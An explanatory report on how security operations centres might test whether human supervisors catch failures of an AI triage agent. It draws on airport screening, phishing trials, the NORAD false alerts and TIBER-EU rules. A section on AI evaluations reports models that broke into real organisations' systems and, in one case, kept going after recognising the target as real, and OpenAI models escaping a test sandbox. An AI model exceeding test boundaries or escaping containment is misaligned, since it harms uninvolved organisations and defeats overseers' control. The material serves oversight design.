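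### Pictures of weapons in real bags

Airport screeners, the security officers who inspect X-ray images of bags, almost never see a real bomb. Threat image projection (TIP) software gives them something to find by adding an X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The picture is a test signal for a person rather than a tool. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for industrial inspectors and people monitoring radar.

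*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) describes how TIP worked at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The software held about 1,000 pictures, with four views of each object. It chose one at random and placed it at a random position in the image of a bag passing through the machine. About 2.9% of bags received a picture. A screener who suspected a prohibited item pressed a button, and the screen immediately showed whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener inspected the bag again without the picture; otherwise, staff searched the bag. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) adds that a screener who doesn't respond within a set time sees a message about the missed picture.

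The usual score is the hit rate, the percentage of projected pictures that the screener detects. In the European Union, a screener who scores below a threshold has to take extra training, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

The hit rate ignores false alarms, which are hard to count in cabin baggage. If a screener presses the button for a bag with no projected picture, the bag may contain a real knife or a bottle that breaks the rules on liquids. Hofer and Schwaninger found that the rate of these alarms ranged from 0% to 19% among 333 screeners, so two screeners with the same hit rate could differ widely in d′. Airports can count false alarms more reliably in hold baggage, because those screeners often work out of sight of the passengers. The software can show them a complete image of an imaginary bag, with or without a bomb, and any alarm on a harmless one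 is false.

### How many pictures make a reliable score

A score's reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences in performance. The rest is luck, such as whether a screener happened to get easy pictures. Buser and colleagues estimated it by splitting each screener's responses at random into two halves and correlating the two hit rates across all screeners. The Spearman–Brown formula then predicts the reliability of a longer test:

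r₂ = k r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ that of a test k times as long. In the first half-year, a score based on 93 pictures had a reliability of 0.7. With k = 4, the formula gives 2.8/3.1, or 0.90, so reaching 0.9 takes almost four times as many pictures. The researchers put the number at 357. They consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person tested.

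By the last half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.7 required 189 pictures per screener, and reaching 0.9 required 728, more than any screener had seen. The average hit rate had risen to about 90%, so good screeners could score only slightly higher than average ones. Hofer and Schwaninger had the same problem with cabin-baggage screeners, whose hit rates were very high and whose scores on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33 over seven months. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, who saw harder images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen months.

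### Rare targets and feedback

Airports also use TIP to counter the prevalence effect. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) attributes this effect to a shift in how readily people report a target. The projected pictures make targets far more common, so a screener who can't tell them from real weapons has good reason to stay willing to report one.

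This reasoning fails if the projections look different from real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose objects in a tray and 8% for images of bags. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could earn high scores and still miss a real weapon. Buser and colleagues also pass on a warning that screeners may assume a bag is harmless once the system indicates it contains no projection.

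TIP records can also show how detection changes during a watch. *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre CASRA, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes.

The evidence that feedback improves detection is indirect. Riz à Porta and colleagues reason that feedback motivates people and that motivated people do better on mental tasks. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the hit rate rose over four years in which screeners received constant feedback. But experience, training and better recruitment could also have raised it. Screeners could also have remembered some of the pictures, because the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. Neither study compared screeners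 who received feedback with screeners who did not, so neither can show how much of the improvement came from feedback.

### Covert tests with real objects

In a covert test, somebody posing as a passenger tries to carry a real or simulated weapon through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues analysed 1,184 tests with the weapon in a bag, and screeners found it in 79%. The screeners' hit rate was higher in threat image projection (TIP), so a TIP hit rate of 90% at an airport doesn't mean its staff will find 90% of real weapons.

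Screeners with better TIP scores found more of the hidden objects. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly one and a half times the odds of detection, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. This relationship is useful for comparing groups, but too weak to predict whether one screener will find an object in one bag. The researchers used TIP results from up to six months before and after each covert test, so some screeners' TIP scores may have improved because they had failed the test. In an earlier study that they summarise, TIP and covert test scores correlated at 0.31 in one dataset and not at all in another.

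The difficulty of the test mattered more. The odds of finding an object in the hardest group were about an eighth of those in the easiest. If screeners found 90% of the easiest objects, they would find about 52% of the hardest. The size of the gap is uncertain because the airport's quality-control team reassessed the difficulty after each test, when it already knew whether the screener had succeeded.

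American results look far worse. In 2015 ABC News, citing officials briefed on the results, reported that undercover Department of Homeland Security investigators had got past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. The detection rate was therefore 4% (exact 95% confidence interval about 1% to 12%). Two years later, Good Morning America reported that results had improved in a new round of tests, though lawmakers still described them as poor.

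American screeners are unlikely to be that much worse than European ones. The European figure covers only bag inspection, in tests that the airport ran itself. The American investigators tried to get past the whole checkpoint, including the body search. In one case the metal detector sounded, but the officer who searched the tester missed a fake explosive taped to his back. A SOC's detection rate would likewise depend on how hard its testers tried to hide the faults, so the rate would mean little without a description of those faults.

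Tests can also be too easy because staff know about them. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which handles screening at US airports, lets local staff run some of its covert tests. GAO found that a test coordinator's presence at the checkpoint may have alerted screeners to the test. To check the local results, the TSA had teams from headquarters run the same tests and compared detection rates, according to GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019). A company could do the same by having outsiders repeat some of its SOC's tests. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues more broadly that such tests should be independent.

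The people who run a checkpoint need the result of a covert test, even though testers need secrecy beforehand. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding from a recent round of covert tests to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Five months after the report, the inspector general was still waiting for the TSA's required response.

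### Fake phishing emails

Companies send simulated phishing emails to see which employees click the link and which report the message. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) used such emails to test training at an American financial technology company. They randomly assigned employees to three groups. Of the 12,511 employees who completed the study, 6,023 watched videos and took a quiz, 6,026 also did interactive exercises, and 462 had no training until the study was over. Within three months, each employee received one of 19 fake emails.

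Security staff had rated the difficulty of the emails beforehand with the Phish Scale, a method from the US standards agency NIST. The scale combines the number of visible warning signs, such as spelling mistakes, with how well the message fits the recipient's normal work. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. A company could therefore halve its click rate just by switching from hard emails to easy ones.

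Training made no clear difference. Trained employees clicked slightly more often than untrained ones (10.5% against 9.8%) and reported slightly more often (9.7% against 8.9%), but chance could easily explain both gaps. The interactive exercises had no measurable additional effect. Because the untrained group was small, a modest benefit is still possible. The true effect of training on clicks could be anywhere from a decrease of about 2 percentage points to an increase of 3.5.

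The effect of training may also depend on how hard the email is. Training seemed to reduce clicks on hard emails by nine or ten points more than on easy ones. Rozema and Davis count this difference as not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual limit of 0.05. If the researchers distributed the emails evenly, only about 170 untrained people received a hard one, so another trial would have to confirm the pattern. Two other large field trials that Rozema and Davis summarise, one with more than 19,000 employees and another with more than 19,500 healthcare staff, also found little or no benefit from training.

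At least 80% of the employees neither clicked nor reported. Some presumably recognised the email as phishing and deleted it, and others may never have read it. A low click rate is therefore poor evidence that people noticed anything wrong, and a report is much better evidence. Both counts contain errors. Security software can register a click when it scans a link, and the report count omits employees who phone the help desk.

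Half of the reports that did arrive came within 21 minutes, and 90% came within about 19 hours. In nine of the 17 cases that Rozema and Davis analysed, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked on it. In those cases, the first report typically came about half an hour before the first click, which gives a security team a short time to remove the other copies.

This protection depends on having many recipients. If each employee has a 9.6% chance of reporting an email, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of 25 recipients reports it is 92%. With two recipients it is 18%. A SOC often has only two or three people on duty, so it can't rely on numbers to make up for what each person misses. The supervisors have more training than the average employee and watching for problems is their job, but they share the same screens and habits, which makes them more likely to miss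 the same things.

### Attention checks for train drivers

A train driver may have little to do for long stretches, especially when software controls the speed. Many trains therefore have a vigilance device, such as a dead man's handle or pedal, which the driver must either hold down or press when periodically prompted. If the driver doesn't, the train normally brakes.

The device can detect a driver who has collapsed, but it is much less useful for detecting one whose mind has wandered. The reminder and the correct response are always the same, so after thousands of repetitions drivers respond without much thought. The response doesn't depend on what is happening on the line, so a driver who has just overlooked a red signal can still answer the reminder correctly. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments and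 studies of working railways in which drivers developed such automatic responses.

Their own experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Fourteen professional drivers drove a simulated train for 15 minutes, did a memory task for an hour, and then drove for another 15 minutes. The simulator regulated the speed, so they only had to operate the dead man's handle, monitor the speed and sound the horn when they saw an orange marker by the track. Their average sleepiness rose from 3.2 to 5.5 on a nine-point scale, but they missed about as many reminders in the second drive (an average of 0.43) as in the first (0.47).

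None of the differences in the study was statistically significant, and an hour of hard mental work tires people differently from hours of monotony. The drivers also responded to the orange markers faster in the second drive, averaging 3.7 seconds instead of 4.5. Bosch and colleagues put this down mainly to practice, but the faster responses mean the drivers were still watching the line. The experiment suggests that people can answer reminders just as well when they are sleepier, but it doesn't show that these drivers had stopped paying attention.

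A SOC would have the same problem if it asked supervisors to click a button every half-hour to confirm they were watching the triage agent. A better prompt would ask a question they can answer only by checking the agent's work, such as which of five randomly chosen alerts it closed on the weakest evidence. Even that would test only whether supervisors look when prompted, and they might open no closed alerts between prompts.

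### Spotting a threat and noticing a broken machine

These tests are designed to run on working equipment. The person being tested has to spot a threat or answer a prompt, whereas a supervisor has to notice that the machine itself has stopped working properly. The table gives an example of a malfunction that each test leaves out.

| Test | What a pass shows | Malfunction it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
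| Threat image projection | The screener recognised a weapon on the screen | The X-ray machine keeps showing the image of an earlier bag |
| Covert test | The checkpoint stopped a weapon | The metal detector no longer sounds |
| Simulated phishing | An employee recognised and reported an email | The mail filter lets every message through |
| Train driver's reminder | The driver was able to respond | The system that should stop the train at a red signal has failed |

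Covert tests come closest to showing whether screeners notice failed equipment, because a tester could walk through a broken metal detector with a gun. But the testers would record only that the checkpoint had missed the gun. To learn whether the screeners had noticed the fault, they would have to switch the detector off on purpose and time how long it took someone to report it. None of the airport studies above did this.

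A screener has to judge every bag, so a TIP hit rate mainly measures recognition once a person is looking. It can't be used to estimate how often supervisors notice failures, because they may not check every closure. If supervisors looked at only 30% of wrong closures and recognised 79% of those, the same share that screeners found in covert tests, they would notice about 24% of all wrong closures.

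The phishing results on training don't apply directly either, because they concern ordinary employees who watched videos about deceptive emails. They don't show whether security professionals would benefit from practising on a triage agent that visibly fails. But they are a good reason to test any such training against an untrained group, and to make that group larger than the phishing study's, which had 462 of the 12,511 employees.

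The lessons about measurement carry over better, because they don't depend on what the person is looking for. Testers should rate the difficulty of each injected fault before they use it, so that knowing who missed it can't bias the rating. They also have to keep changing the faults. If supervisors see the same broad exemption four times, their scores may rise only because they remember it.

Scoring individual supervisors reliably would take far more tests than most SOCs could run. If supervisors varied in skill as much as the airport's screeners did in the first half-year, and each faced one injected fault a week, a SOC would need almost two years to collect the 93 results for each supervisor that give a reliability of 0.7, and nearly seven years to collect the 357 that give 0.9. It could use the whole team's results much sooner to compare displays, alarms or procedures, but would have little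 basis for rewarding or disciplining one supervisor.

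## The risks of injecting faults into live security systems

A SOC can collect results faster by testing more often, but every fault injected into a live system can do harm. If testers make a triage agent close malicious emails to see whether a supervisor notices, the agent may also close an email from a real attacker. In other fields, tests have caused a false nuclear alert, led a political party to report an attack that was not happening, and reached the networks of companies not involved in the test.

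### How a test can do harm

The most obvious danger is a real attack while the fault is active. Suppose testers withhold login records from the agent for four hours, and in the second hour an attacker logs in with a stolen password. The agent has no record of the login, so the attack may go unnoticed until long after the test. The fault ends early if the supervisor reports it, so the system stays exposed longest when supervisors fail to notice.

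Supervisors may also dismiss a real failure as a test. If the system really fails twice a year and testers inject one fault a week, a supervisor who assumes that every failure is a test will be right 96% of the time. Testers can make the same mistake. If a supervisor tells them that the agent is closing phishing emails, they may recognise the fault they injected and tell her to ignore it, even if one of the emails came from a real attacker.

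Other software may act on the false information testers inject before anyone can stop it. If testers change the verdict on a test email to "harmless", a mail filter that learns from the agent's verdicts might start trusting everything from the same sender. A company that monitors several clients could spread the mistake to all of them, much as CrowdStrike's automatic updates carried one defect to millions of machines. Test data can also reach people outside the test, who then respond as they would to a real attack.

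Removing the fault can go wrong too. Testers might restore the agent's settings but overlook the copy on a backup server, and the fault would return the next time staff switched to that server.

The testers' software and results would also be very useful to an attacker. An attacker who gained control of the software could change verdicts, hold back containment and show a stopped component as healthy. The results list the faults that supervisors tend to miss.

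### How much exposure a test adds

Suppose that attacks which only the triage agent would stop arrive once every 30 days on average, at random times. If the agent is out of action for a total of t days, the chance that at least one attack arrives in that time is

1 − e^(−t/30)

where e is about 2.718. For one four-hour test, t is 1/6 and the chance is about 0.6%. Fifty such tests in a year add up to 8.3 days, and the chance rises to about 24%. The table shows how different arrangements change this figure.

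| Fifty four-hour tests a year | Chance that at least one attack gets through because of the tests |
|---|---|
| The agent is the only protection | 24% |
| A temporary second control stops 90% of the attacks | 2.7% |
| The fault affects only 5% of mailboxes, and attackers choose mailboxes at random | 1.4% |
| Testers use replayed data and leave the live agent alone | 0% |
| The agent is the only protection, and one restoration in 100 fails unnoticed for 30 days | 45% |

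The second control could be an unaltered copy of the agent that receives the same emails and sends its verdicts to the people running the test. The table is based on the assumption that this control stops 90% of the attacks rather than all of them, because somebody has to read the verdicts and act on them in time. A replay leaves the live agent's protection intact, but a colleague has to watch the live queue while the supervisor takes part in the exercise.

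Failed restorations can add more exposure than the tests themselves. If one restoration in 100 fails and the fault remains for 30 days, each test adds an average of 7.2 hours of unplanned exposure, on top of the four planned hours. If the testers found every failed restoration within a day, the yearly risk would be about 25% instead of 45%.

Whether such risks are worth taking depends on how long real failures last without testing. Suppose the agent silently fails twice a year and supervisors take 15 days to notice each failure. The system is then exposed for 30 days a year, with a 63% chance that an attack gets through. If the organisation runs fifty tests a year and uses the results to cut the delay to three days, real failures account for six days of exposure and the tests for 8.3, which lowers the chance to 38%. With only 12 tests a year, the chance would be 23% if they led to the same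 improvement. If the organisation runs fifty tests and changes nothing, the chance rises to 72%.

These figures depend on an assumed attack rate, which few organisations know for their own network. The formula also assumes that attackers arrive at random. An attacker who learned the test schedule could wait for a gap in the defences, so the schedule needs to be kept secret from outsiders as well as supervisors.

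### A test that looked like a nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a mass attack on North America. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributes the error to test scenario data that had accidentally entered the live warning computers. Declassified documents in National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) show that the same false attack appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters that controlled American nuclear bombers. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off without him.

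According to a memoir by former CIA director Robert Gates, the president's national security adviser was a minute away from calling the president when he heard that other warning systems had reported no launches. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* states that the test data had appeared for only three minutes, but NORAD needed eight to conclude that no attack was under way.

The documents describe software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers. Its output somehow reached the regular warning display. Newspapers reported instead that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

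NORAD had run its tests on the same computers that warned of real attacks. Its staff had already asked for a separate test computer, but the Air Force had no money for one. After the false alert, NORAD got a separate $16 million test centre. Independent evidence protected NORAD on the day of the alert, since the satellites and radars did not show any missiles. A SOC that injects false data needs a similar source of evidence that the fault cannot affect.

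Two more false alerts followed in June 1980. NORAD checked its communication lines by regularly sending messages in the format of a missile warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June a faulty component replaced some of the zeros with other digits, and bomber crews started their engines. On 6 June the component failed again while NORAD was running its computers to find the cause, and bomber forces took defensive measures a second time. GAO reports that NORAD then adopted a separate format for its line checks.

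A SOC can only partly use that solution, because supervisors would recognise test emails at once if they looked different from real ones. Testers can instead keep a list of every test item where supervisors don't look, and use it to immediately identify any item that turns up in the wrong place.

### A phishing test that the owner did not know about

In August 2018 the US Democratic National Committee (DNC) mistook a test for an attack. *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (Barrow, 2018) reports that two outside companies told the DNC's security chief, Bob Lord, that they had found a website imitating the login page of VoteBuilder, the party's voter database. The hosting company suspended the site's account, and the DNC contacted federal law enforcement. In the DNC's first statement, quoted in WHYY's *DNC reports attempted cyberattack to feds, says no compromise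 of voter database*, Lord said the committee had prevented a hack.

By Thursday, investigators had traced the account to a contractor that Michigan Democrats had hired to test their security. Lord later said, in a statement published by the news site Rappler, that neither the DNC, VoteBuilder nor any vendor had authorised the test. The Michigan party was one of many users of a shared database and could not approve a test on the owner's behalf. Lord told Barrow that he wanted to encourage phishing tests, but that testers have to notify everyone who might otherwise raise the alarm.

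The website was online but not yet ready for use, so the response began before the test had started. Lord took the speed of that response as a sign that the party's security had improved since Russian hackers broke in two years earlier. He may be right, but the episode also caused a public false alarm before an election and an unnecessary report to law enforcement.

A SOC whose triage agent runs in a vendor's cloud is in a similar position to the Michigan party. If the vendor's engineers see someone altering the agent's verdicts, they may reasonably suspect a break-in and suspend the customer's account.

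### AI evaluations that reached real organisations

The most recent case comes from tests of AI models' ability to attack computers, not from tests of supervisors. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional organisation's machines and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environment.

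Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six (about one in 23,500) in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, across three incidents. In one, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software the model had published ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. In the third, the model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

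A test boundary, like a defence system, can fail without anyone noticing. The boundary in these tests existed only in the instructions. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July, and the two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

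Anthropic had also run the models without the safeguards it applies to its public products, to measure what the models could do. It says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Removing a protection for a test, or injecting a fault into a triage agent, is reasonable only if the test stays within its boundary.

Anthropic also could not rely on the model under test to stay within the boundary. In all four runs of the first incident, the model eventually identified the system it had reached as real, and continued. This is Anthropic's own account. When the company published it, it was still discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

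Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed a different kind of failure two days earlier. OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A check before the test can find a missing boundary, as in Anthropic's case, but only monitoring during the test can detect a break in an existing one, as in OpenAI's.

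### European rules for tests on live systems

European financial regulators have the most detailed public rules for security tests on live systems. In a threat-led penetration test, hired attackers called the red team imitate real criminals and try to break into a bank's live systems. The bank's defenders, called the blue team, don't know it is a test. The few people who do know form a control team, which manages the test and can stop it.

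The European Central Bank (ECB) coordinates TIBER-EU, a common method for these tests that national authorities can choose to adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes such tests compulsory for some institutions. Significant institutions must run one at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA*. The European Commission's technical standards, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), contain the detailed requirements and closely follow TIBER-EU.

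These rules were written for simulated attacks, which leave the bank's defences at full strength, so a real attacker who arrives during the test faces the usual obstacles. An injected fault, by contrast, weakens the defences. A SOC that tests its supervisors can copy much of the European procedure, but it needs stricter rules where weakened defences add risk.

### Safeguards before the fault starts

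Before injecting a fault, the testers need written approval from the owner of every system it could affect, including the vendor and any clients whose networks the SOC monitors. Under DORA, the bank's management body approves the scope of the test, and then a public authority approves it. The bank has six months to submit the scope document. A SOC that injects a fault every week could not follow such a procedure each time, but its management could approve a list of faults once, with limits on each, and review it whenever the testers want to add a fault.

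The scope defines which accounts and machines the fault may affect, and for how long. Technical limits should enforce it, so that the injector cannot alter a verdict outside five test mailboxes. The testers should try to exceed those limits before the test starts, a check that would have exposed Anthropic's open connection. The injector's access should also expire automatically, so that nobody can misuse it later. The European Commission forbids testers from including systems outside the scope without authorisation, making uncontrolled changes, or deliberately interrupting critical services. *How to use chaos engineering in incident response*, by Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends starting in a staging environment, a copy of the live system that customers don't use.

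The control team must include someone with the authority to stop the test and someone who hears immediately what supervisors are reporting. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping the team as small as possible, usually with one senior executive whom the others can consult in confidence. The team's leader needs a deputy who is always available. The team must also be independent of both the red team and the blue team. In a SOC, this means the person who injects the fault should not decide whether to stop the test, since they may be reluctant to lose a result.

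This independence takes a lot of staff time. The leader of a control team spends between about 410 and 950 hours on one test over some 60 weeks, based on the ECB's estimates of weekly hours. A SOC of ten people could not spare that much time, though a four-hour fault on five mailboxes needs far less planning than a three-month attack on a bank.

The second protection has to be running before the fault starts. It might be the unaltered copy of the agent, or an analyst outside the test who reviews every alert that the faulty agent closes. The European standards do not require anything like it, presumably because a red-team test does not switch off the first protection.

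### Safeguards during and after the fault

Abort conditions are events that end a test immediately. The testers have to write them down beforehand, because during a test it is tempting to wait a few more minutes for the supervisor to notice the fault. For the triage agent, the conditions could include a wrong verdict on a real user's email, an automatic action against a real account, a suspected attack anywhere on the network, or loss of contact with the control team. A timer should also remove the fault after four hours, in case everyone forgets it.

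European rules leave more to the judgement of the control team's leader, who may suspend a test in exceptional circumstances, such as a risk of damage or disruption. The ECB gives examples of when to step in, such as when the defenders are about to shut down critical servers or have reported the incident to the police. The DNC's call to federal law enforcement was this kind of escalation, but there was no control team to intercept it. Automatic limits suit injected faults better, since software can spread a wrong verdict faster than a person can decide to intervene. AWS offers a tool that automatically stops an experiment when a chosen alarm goes off.

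During a test, supervisors should treat every failure as real, and only the control team may declare that something is a test, after matching it against the list of test items. If a real attack begins, the control team removes the fault and tells the supervisors exactly what was wrong and since when. The ECB, by contrast, advises the control team to disclose as little as possible when an escalation gets out of hand, so that the test can continue. Limiting disclosure may be sensible while a bank's defences are intact, but supervisors fighting a real attack need to know which of their records are missing.

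After the test, somebody has to verify that the system is back to normal, even if the injector reports that it has removed the fault. A second person can compare the agent's settings with the saved copy, send a fresh test signal through the repaired part, and confirm that the agent has re-examined every alert it closed during the test. The European Commission lists incomplete restoration among the risks every control team must assess. It also requires testers to delete the passwords they obtained, remove any hidden access they created, and set kill switches that limit the test's scope and dates.

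The last safeguard is to debrief the supervisors. Under DORA, the defenders learn of the test only when its active phase ends, after at least 12 weeks. The testers then have four weeks to submit their report, and within ten weeks both sides go through the attack together, step by step. A SOC should tell its supervisors sooner. Otherwise a supervisor who caught the agent closing phishing emails may distrust it for months because of a fault her colleagues planted. If other supervisors have not yet faced the same fault, the control team can tell her at the end of her shift and ask her to keep it secret until the round of tests ends.

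### Deceiving and blaming staff

A blind test shows staff false information about a system they rely on. The European Commission justifies secrecy on the grounds that security staff who know about a test would probably be more alert than usual. This is a good reason to hide the date and the type of fault, but not the fact that the organisation runs such tests. Airport screeners, for example, know that their machines project pictures of weapons, but don't know which bag will appear to contain one.

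An employer can ask supervisors for consent in advance and tell them roughly how often it injects faults, what it records and who sees the results. The tests still involve some deception, and a supervisor may wake a colleague at three in the morning or stay late to investigate a problem that her manager invented. Those who miss a fault will learn that others watched them miss it. The harm to trust is hard to predict, and supervisors could become slower to report real faults if they suspect that each one is another test.

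Punishing people for a miss would make this worse and would often punish good supervisors. A supervisor who notices 90% of faults has a 41% chance of missing at least one of five. Supervisors who fear punishment may also report every small irregularity, which raises both the detection rate and the number of false alarms. Or they may hide that they opened a suspicious alert and accepted it, which the testers need to know.

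AWS advises organisations to respond to the results with support instead of blame, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) states that its tests have no pass or fail result. A SOC could go further and give managers only team-level results. It should also decide in advance who is responsible if a real attack succeeds because of an injected fault. The people who approved the test are responsible, even if a more attentive supervisor would have caught the fault in time.

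### Live tests or simulators

The case for live testing is that it captures behaviour that no copy of the system can reproduce. The ECB argues that testing a single system in isolation cannot show how an organisation's people, procedures and technology would cope together with a targeted attack. According to AWS, engineers can make a staging environment identical to the live one, which lowers the risk of moving a test from one to the other. However, a staging environment cannot reproduce the months of trouble-free work that make a supervisor complacent.

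A simulator, by contrast, puts nobody outside it at risk as long as it stays isolated from live systems. Testers can inject faults that would be reckless in a live network, such as the loss of every login record for a week. They also don't have to deceive anyone about whether the company is in danger. NORAD's experience suggests that cost is a poor reason to go without a separate test system.

A simulator can answer most questions about whether supervisors recognise a fault when they see it. Live tests are needed mainly to find out whether supervisors look in the first place, which does not require a dangerous fault. A few wrong verdicts on test mailboxes are enough, because a supervisor who never opens closed alerts will miss those too. Running ten live tests a year instead of fifty would lower the risk in the first row of the table from 24% to about 5%, and confining them to test mailboxes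 would lower it much further. Faults that testers cannot confine, such as the loss of a whole log source, should be tested in a simulator unless an unaltered copy of the defence system is running alongside.

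## What to change when supervisors miss failures

When a test shows that supervisors miss failures, the right remedy depends on which step towards an intervention went wrong. Suppose testers inject 40 faults into a triage agent and supervisors stop seven in time. Of the other 33, four leave no evidence on any screen. Supervisors never open the evidence for 18, open it but see nothing wrong for eight, and recognise three but do not stop them in time. Training supervisors to recognise wrong verdicts could help them catch at most the eight faults whose evidence they opened and misjudged.

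| What the records show | What to change | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The fault left nothing on screen | Add a heartbeat, a count of missing records or a regular test signal | Staff get one more alarm to ignore |
| Nobody opened the evidence | Remove useless alerts, shorten watches, make the review of a sample compulsory | People open the alerts and approve them without thinking |
| Somebody opened the evidence and saw nothing wrong | Train people on real-looking failures, hide the agent's verdict until they have judged for themselves | People learn only the failures they practised |
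| Somebody recognised the fault but nobody stopped it in time | Let the person on duty pause the system, and rehearse doing so | A mistaken pause leaves alerts untriaged |

Equifax belongs in the first row. Its staff recognised the attack as soon as a new certificate let them see the traffic, so training them beforehand would not have helped.

### Getting supervisors to look

If nobody opens the evidence, there may be too much of it. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a submarine's security display that can list an intruder's connection alongside an outdated printer and a low-disk warning. The sailor on watch can fix some of the problems, but others have to wait for a depot, and some alerts never clear. The sailor learns to ignore the list because it includes alerts that nobody on board can act on. Hospitals have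 the same problem. The paper cites research in which at least 85% of clinical alarms were invalid, and staff responded more slowly to real emergencies as a result.

Shorter watches help only if supervisors' attention is fading. They would not cure alert fatigue, and there is little evidence for a 30-minute limit.

Requiring supervisors to review a sample of closed alerts makes them open those alerts, but they can still agree with whatever the agent decided. When analysts in Bono's experiment saw the agent's verdict, they caught 54% of the malicious emails it had labelled harmless, compared with 83% when they did not see it.

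Suppose again that an agent closes 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them wrongly, and a supervisor reviews 100 at random. At those rates, the supervisor would first notice a wrong closure after 19 days on average with the verdict visible, and after under 13 with it hidden. But hiding the verdict would also create about 21 more false alarms a day, because Bono's analysts called more harmless emails malicious when they could not see it. Both detection rates would probably be lower in practice, because only one in 1,000 closures here is wrong, whereas one in 20 of the emails that Bono's agent called harmless was malicious.

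### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Hiding the AI's answer until the user has committed to their own is an example of cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts automatic agreement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that such designs can reduce overreliance on AI. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others. A SOC that adopts the method should expect complaints, and smaller gains among supervisors who dislike mental effort.

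Later results are mixed. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions, but three versions of it failed in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Thinking Twice* (2026) found that people solved brain teasers better when they tried alone before getting an AI's help. The AI in that study always gave helpful answers, so the study didn't test whether trying alone first protects people from wrong answers. The medical experts who judged tumour samples alone first still sometimes gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

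Explanations can help if they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For a closed phishing alert, showing the sender's address and the link's real destination next to the verdict would probably help more than a paragraph of reasoning.

### Training with visible failures

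*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people catch more of an automated aid's failures if they have already seen it fail in training. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. The aid was meant to raise an alarm whenever something broke and name the cause, but the researchers warned everyone that it could fail. For half the students, it then worked perfectly through ten practice faults. For the others, it gave no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had done at finding the faults.

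In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked it. The first group had apparently learned from the earlier miss what the second had learned in training, but in a SOC that earlier miss could be a real attack.

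The training did not protect students from wrong advice. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, in about equal numbers from both groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. A SOC should therefore let trainees experience both an agent that stops without warning and an agent that wrongly closes malicious emails.

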